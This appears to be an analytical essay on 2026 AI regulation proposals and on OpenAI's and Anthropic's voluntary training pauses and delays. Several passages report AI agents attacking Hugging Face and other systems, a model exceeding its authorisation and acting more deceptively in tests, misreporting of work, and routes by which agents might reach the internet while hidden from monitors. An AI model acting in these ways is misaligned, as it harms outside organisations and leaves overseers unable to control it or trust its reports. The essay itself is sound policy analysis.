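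Amodei published his proposal a few hours earlier, and it is mainly about enforcement. He wants Congress to require:

- risk assessments before a developer starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release
- tests and audits by a government agency or by organisations it licenses
- embedded evaluators at every frontier developer
- a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which the agency could extend, before a much more capable model helps to improve its successors
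- a ban on training or deploying models above certain levels of capability without matching safeguards

Officials could block internal training and use as well as public releases, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains. That would close the gap in the EU's rules and take the final decision away from the chief executive, who currently has to weigh safety against revenue. Amodei considered limiting the computing power companies devote to capability growth, but he preferred thresholds set by a regulator. This approach would therefore depend heavily on an agency that may not have enough people who understand the models.

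The proposals could be combined. Pachocki's offers a possible measure, Altman and Brockman's offers a way to raise the limit over time, and Amodei's offers someone to enforce it. The disagreement about enforcement matters most, because a company that loses by obeying a voluntary limit can leave the agreement just when the limit matters.

### How common rules would change the incentives

In the earlier numerical example, a developer broke its promise to stop when a close rival made continuing worth 15 instead of 10, more than the expected penalty of 10.8. A fine could make the developer keep its promise, but only if it added more than 4.2 to the expected penalty. A rule that also stopped the rival could reduce the value of continuing to 10 again, so the existing penalty would be enough. Rules that apply to every company can therefore work with modest fines, as long as each company expects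 the others to obey.

As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they expect this only if they can see one another's progress. Embedded evaluators could report that progress without passing on trade secrets. A law could also settle executives' worries about whether competition law allows such an agreement.

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that hurt smaller competitors. In 2025 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was trying to write the industry's rules for its own benefit. In October 2026 somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of its lobbyists promised to revise the provisions on whether federal rules would override state laws. A month later Amodei wrote that federal law should set a minimum and that states should be free to go further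 in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they have complied with the regulations, which a company seeking protection would be unlikely to ask for. But he may have changed his position partly because of the leak. UA.News cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that the real push for regulation happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas companies and the public are arguing about AI openly.

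Some rules favour incumbents, while others help their competitors. If audits and evaluators cost every developer $50 million a year, they would take a tenth of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but less than a thousandth of Anthropic's at its recent annual rate. Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most start-ups but not a new company trying to reach it. A cap on capability would help competitors, because the leaders would have to wait at the limit while others caught up. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would support licences and audits but resist a cap.

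Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban has the advantage that nobody has to decide when safeguards are good enough. But lawmakers would still have to define superintelligence well enough for an inspector to recognise it during training, which would require measurements much like those Pachocki is looking for.

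Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November, but Trump opposes broad restrictions and could veto them. His main argument is competition with China. As Mowshowitz summarises it, Amodei's reply is that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten controls on advanced chips. His argument is sound for a limited delay. If American companies were nine months ahead and a rule delayed them by two, they would still be seven months ahead. If the rule added a further two months of delay with each new generation of models, and Chinese developers faced no similar rule, the lead would be gone after five generations.

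A lasting slowdown would therefore need either China to take part or controls strict enough to keep Chinese companies behind, and pursuing either makes the other harder to achieve. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called Amodei's September proposal a "Cold War playbook", and tighter chip controls are unlikely to change his mind.

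## What costly pauses and delays show

No law yet requires American developers to slow down together, so each company decides for itself when to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both did in the second half of 2026. Customers, regulators and rivals would like to know whether either company would do it again if the delay were longer or a competitor were closer.

What a pause shows depends partly on why the company slowed down. A company that was responding to an incident might otherwise have continued at full speed. If it was following a rule it had written earlier, outsiders learn that it kept to the rule despite a sacrifice of that size. A pause can also be a costly signal, which reveals more about the company's motives, or a lasting commitment, which changes what it will do next time. A single pause can be more than one of these.

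According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported since July 2026 that AI models under test did things their developers had not planned or had prohibited, sometimes to other organisations' systems.

### OpenAI's summer slowdown

The first of two reasons OpenAI slowed down that summer was its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed its workloads one by one and let some resume under new controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

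The second reason was Astra, a model that had no part in the attack. In early August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. This part of the slowdown followed a rule OpenAI already had. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, required the company to slow down until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

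OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). That may be true of the controls on Astra, but OpenAI's own post links the first shutdown to the attack.

Smaller training runs, tests and work on customer products continued throughout. On 18 August, OpenAI was still delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs gave it more evidence that its models were aligned. It didn't say how much evidence would be enough.

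OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told *Fortune* that the computing for its investigation of the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Idle chips could have cost more. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If that many stood idle for two weeks at an assumed price of $2 an hour each, that would cost about $67 million, though OpenAI could reduce the amount by using the chips for other work. The lost time probably hurt OpenAI more than these expenses. The new monitoring is a continuing expense because it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

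OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Willison (2026), a blogger on software and AI, noted that Astra scored five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and also trailed a new model from Meta. The pause may have contributed to this, but a company can fall five points behind without pausing. Three days after the release, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aimed to build an automated AI researcher safely, so it was still trying to speed up AI research even though it had changed its precautions.

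### Eleven days in September

After another incident, on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI ended the affected training run about two and a half hours later. Under the procedure it had announced in August, staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss the most serious type of alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was of that type, they took about five times that long to stop the run.

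The September pause was broader than the one in August but lasted only 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents look for weaknesses in its research systems, then fixed what they found. It also barred internet access during frontier training, as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported.

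These repairs suggest that the pause was more than symbolic. But OpenAI set the condition for restarting and decided when that condition was met. It concluded that agents had no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but routes that are harder to exploit could still exist. Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research reported several more flaws in OpenAI's internal systems.

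### The model OpenAI held back

During this pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, although the September incident involved a different model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had exceeded its authorisation and, in tests, had been more deceptive than its predecessor.

OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The model's replacement came out in mid-November, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for a new model. OpenAI gave no figure for the lost sales, and it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Jain said the model had not quite met the bar, but did not say what score it would have needed.

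A company interested only in sales might have made the same decision, because customers dislike an assistant that misreports its work. Releasing a new model while training was paused would also have looked reckless. The timing was awkward, though, because OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often unveiled products.

### Anthropic's pauses and its delay

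*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July. The company used the time to build a system that blocks suspicious actions during tests, and it cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Nolan doesn't report the pause's cost or a condition for restarting training. A commentator known as Roon welcomed both companies' pauses but asked them to act next time before something went wrong.

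Anthropic's next delay came closer to this. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. Amodei wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", nor to a credible concern that one had occurred (Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*).

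Mynavi News reported that smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and, according to Scripps News, paused the general release of new ones. It will delay pretraining again if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial in a race" whose leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up almost half of a three-month lead. It looks smaller next to Anthropic's own speed, which METR had put at about twice that of a year earlier. A company that worked at double speed for 46 weeks and stopped for six would still make as much progress in that year as it would have made in 92 weeks at its old pace.

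The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* covers a 2024 interview in which Amodei said pretraining can take months. Customers may therefore not notice this delay until well into 2027, and Anthropic could recover the time by shortening later stages, including the tests before release. To work out what Anthropic gave up, an outsider would need to know when the model came out and how long those tests lasted.

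### The 14-day wait

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use the model in research meant to make later models more capable, but it can use it for safety and security research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. The wait also gives its researchers time to study the model. Amodei argued that even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and said the company might lengthen it.

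Delaying the use of a new model probably slows research only a little, because researchers can keep using older models. Suppose a new model would speed up research by a quarter. A two-week delay would set research back half a week, and four such delays a year would set it back two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would set it back roughly four to six times as much.

The 14-day wait is more predictable than any of the pauses because it has a stated trigger and length. But its length doesn't depend on what the researchers find, so it could end with a worrying result still unexplained. Anthropic must also decide when training has finished, which models advance the frontier, and whether a technique that makes models both safer and more capable counts as safety research.

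### What a pause reveals about motives

| Decision | Did an incident prompt it? | Did an earlier rule require it? | Does it bind the company next time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows work on Astra | No, test results did | Yes | Yes, unless OpenAI changes its framework |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Yes, at least in part | Apparently not | No |
| OpenAI's September pause | Yes | Perhaps for the affected run | No |
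| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | No, test results did | Only a general standard | No |
| Anthropic's summer pauses | Yes | Apparently not | No |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | No, according to Amodei | Apparently not | No, though it may extend the delay |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | No, it is a new rule | Yes, while the trial lasts |

A pause reveals less about a company's motives if an incident came first. Suppose that half of all developers are careful and half care only about their own interests, and that they pause with these invented probabilities:

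| Situation | Careful developer pauses | Self-interested developer pauses | Chance that a developer that paused is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a public incident | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Without one | 30% | 10% | 75% |

Almost any company would pause after a public incident, so a pause that followed one should hardly change the minds of observers who began at 50%. Amodei's statement that no incident caused the delay therefore matters so much, although outsiders can't easily check it. Anthropic was also under other pressures. It had reported incidents in the summer, and about three weeks before the announcement it had admitted meeting its threshold for faster AI progress. If such pressure raised a self-interested developer's chance of pausing from 10% to 20%, the 75% estimate would fall to 60%.

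Models are sometimes late for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2024 Anthropic delayed Opus 3.5 without giving a new date, and The Decoder described similar delays at other companies without attributing them to safety. If the chips or data for Anthropic's next model were not ready in November 2026, the company lost little by waiting. There is no evidence that they weren't ready, but an embedded evaluator could check.

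Competitors kept releasing models, with Muse Wonder in October and GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon in November. There is no sign that any of them waited for a company that had paused. Anthropic's two releases that autumn show it was still competing for customers.

### Other reasons to slow down

Legal exposure explains the emergency pauses well. A company that keeps running agents after they have harmed others invites lawsuits. In August US lawmakers were also stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). OpenAI might also have broken California's SB 53 by ignoring its test results on Astra. Legal exposure explains Anthropic's delay less well, since nobody had a claim against the company over a model it had not yet trained. But California had sued OpenAI two weeks before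 Amodei announced the delay, and the lawsuit may have made every developer more cautious.

Both companies were preparing to sell shares in the summer, and Nolan thought each was trying to look more attentive to safety than the other without losing customers to a more capable rival. A company concerned mainly with its reputation would choose short, well-publicised pauses that didn't affect its existing products, and most of these pauses fit that description. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the delay caused the rise, it wasn't much of a sacrifice for shareholders. But Amodei also wrote that Claude was helping the company replace outside software. Mynavi News reported that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell in response, so Anthropic's investors may have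 been reacting to the same passage.

Anthropic also had business reasons to improve its security. Mathur reported that the company had fixed more than 18,000 security issues and set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. Even a company that cared only about profit might wait for such a cluster before training its most valuable model. But security doesn't fully explain why Anthropic was also reworking its training data and environments to improve alignment. If the clusters are ready in January but the alignment work isn't, Anthropic's decision whether to start training will show more clearly which of the two mattered.

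Both companies also want rules that bind their rivals. When OpenAI described its August pause, Pachocki called for tools to coordinate pacing across laboratories and countries. Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as first steps towards the law he was proposing, and the 14-day wait is a small version of one part of that law. A company can expect to gain from such rules and still believe they would make AI safer. But if getting these rules was an important motive for the voluntary measures, the companies may drop them once Congress has passed a law or refused to.

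Concern for safety is most plausible as a motive where the other motives are weakest. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work into its new secure systems before other work, although its products bring in the revenue. Anthropic began moving product engineers to security in April, before the incidents became public. On Amodei's account, it also accepted the delay to pretraining when it had no incident to answer for. This evidence is modest, and most of it comes from the companies themselves. They probably had several motives, since lawyers, security staff and safety researchers can support the same pause for different reasons.

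### Adler's criticism and the case for flexibility

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer pauses a good first step. But he told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought the companies still lacked serious preventive controls.

Later events at OpenAI support him. The company had another incident 18 days after his remarks appeared. It restarted training on 1 October, but the news reports of it date from about three weeks later. A rival willing to pause only while OpenAI did would have had no reliable way to know when to resume.

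The companies have a reasonable case for flexibility. OpenAI could restart some work quickly because it examined each workload separately. A rule that stopped all work for a fixed period would have stopped safety research too. OpenAI also wrote that it needed a broader approach than its current framework, first published when models were much weaker. Amodei can lengthen Anthropic's delay if the work goes badly, but a fixed six-week pause would end whether or not the company had solved the problem.

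A developer can keep the length of a pause flexible and still announce when it stops and restarts work, what it is testing, and who has checked the results. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a stricter scheme in which, when one developer's model fails an evaluation, others also pause related work, and each resumes only after reaching safety thresholds. Anthropic seems to accept Adler's aim, since it has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

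### What a few self-reported cases can support

These cases show that a leading developer can interrupt frontier training on its own for days or weeks and remain competitive. OpenAI, for example, released a flagship model less than a month after announcing a slowdown. The cases provide little evidence about the effects of a six-month pause, or about what either company would do if it were running short of money.

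The companies also chose which pauses to disclose. Suppose staff ask for a pause fifty times, and managers agree to five, which the company announces. The public sees five pauses and no refusals, just as it would if staff had asked only five times. A developer that has announced no pauses may be careless, may have paused without announcing it, or may have had less reason to pause.

Anthropic has to decide in January 2027 whether to begin pretraining. If it starts on schedule, outsiders will learn little about its concern for safety, because it may have finished the safety work. A further delay would be much stronger evidence of that concern if a rival had just released a better model and an evaluator confirmed that everything except the safety work was ready.
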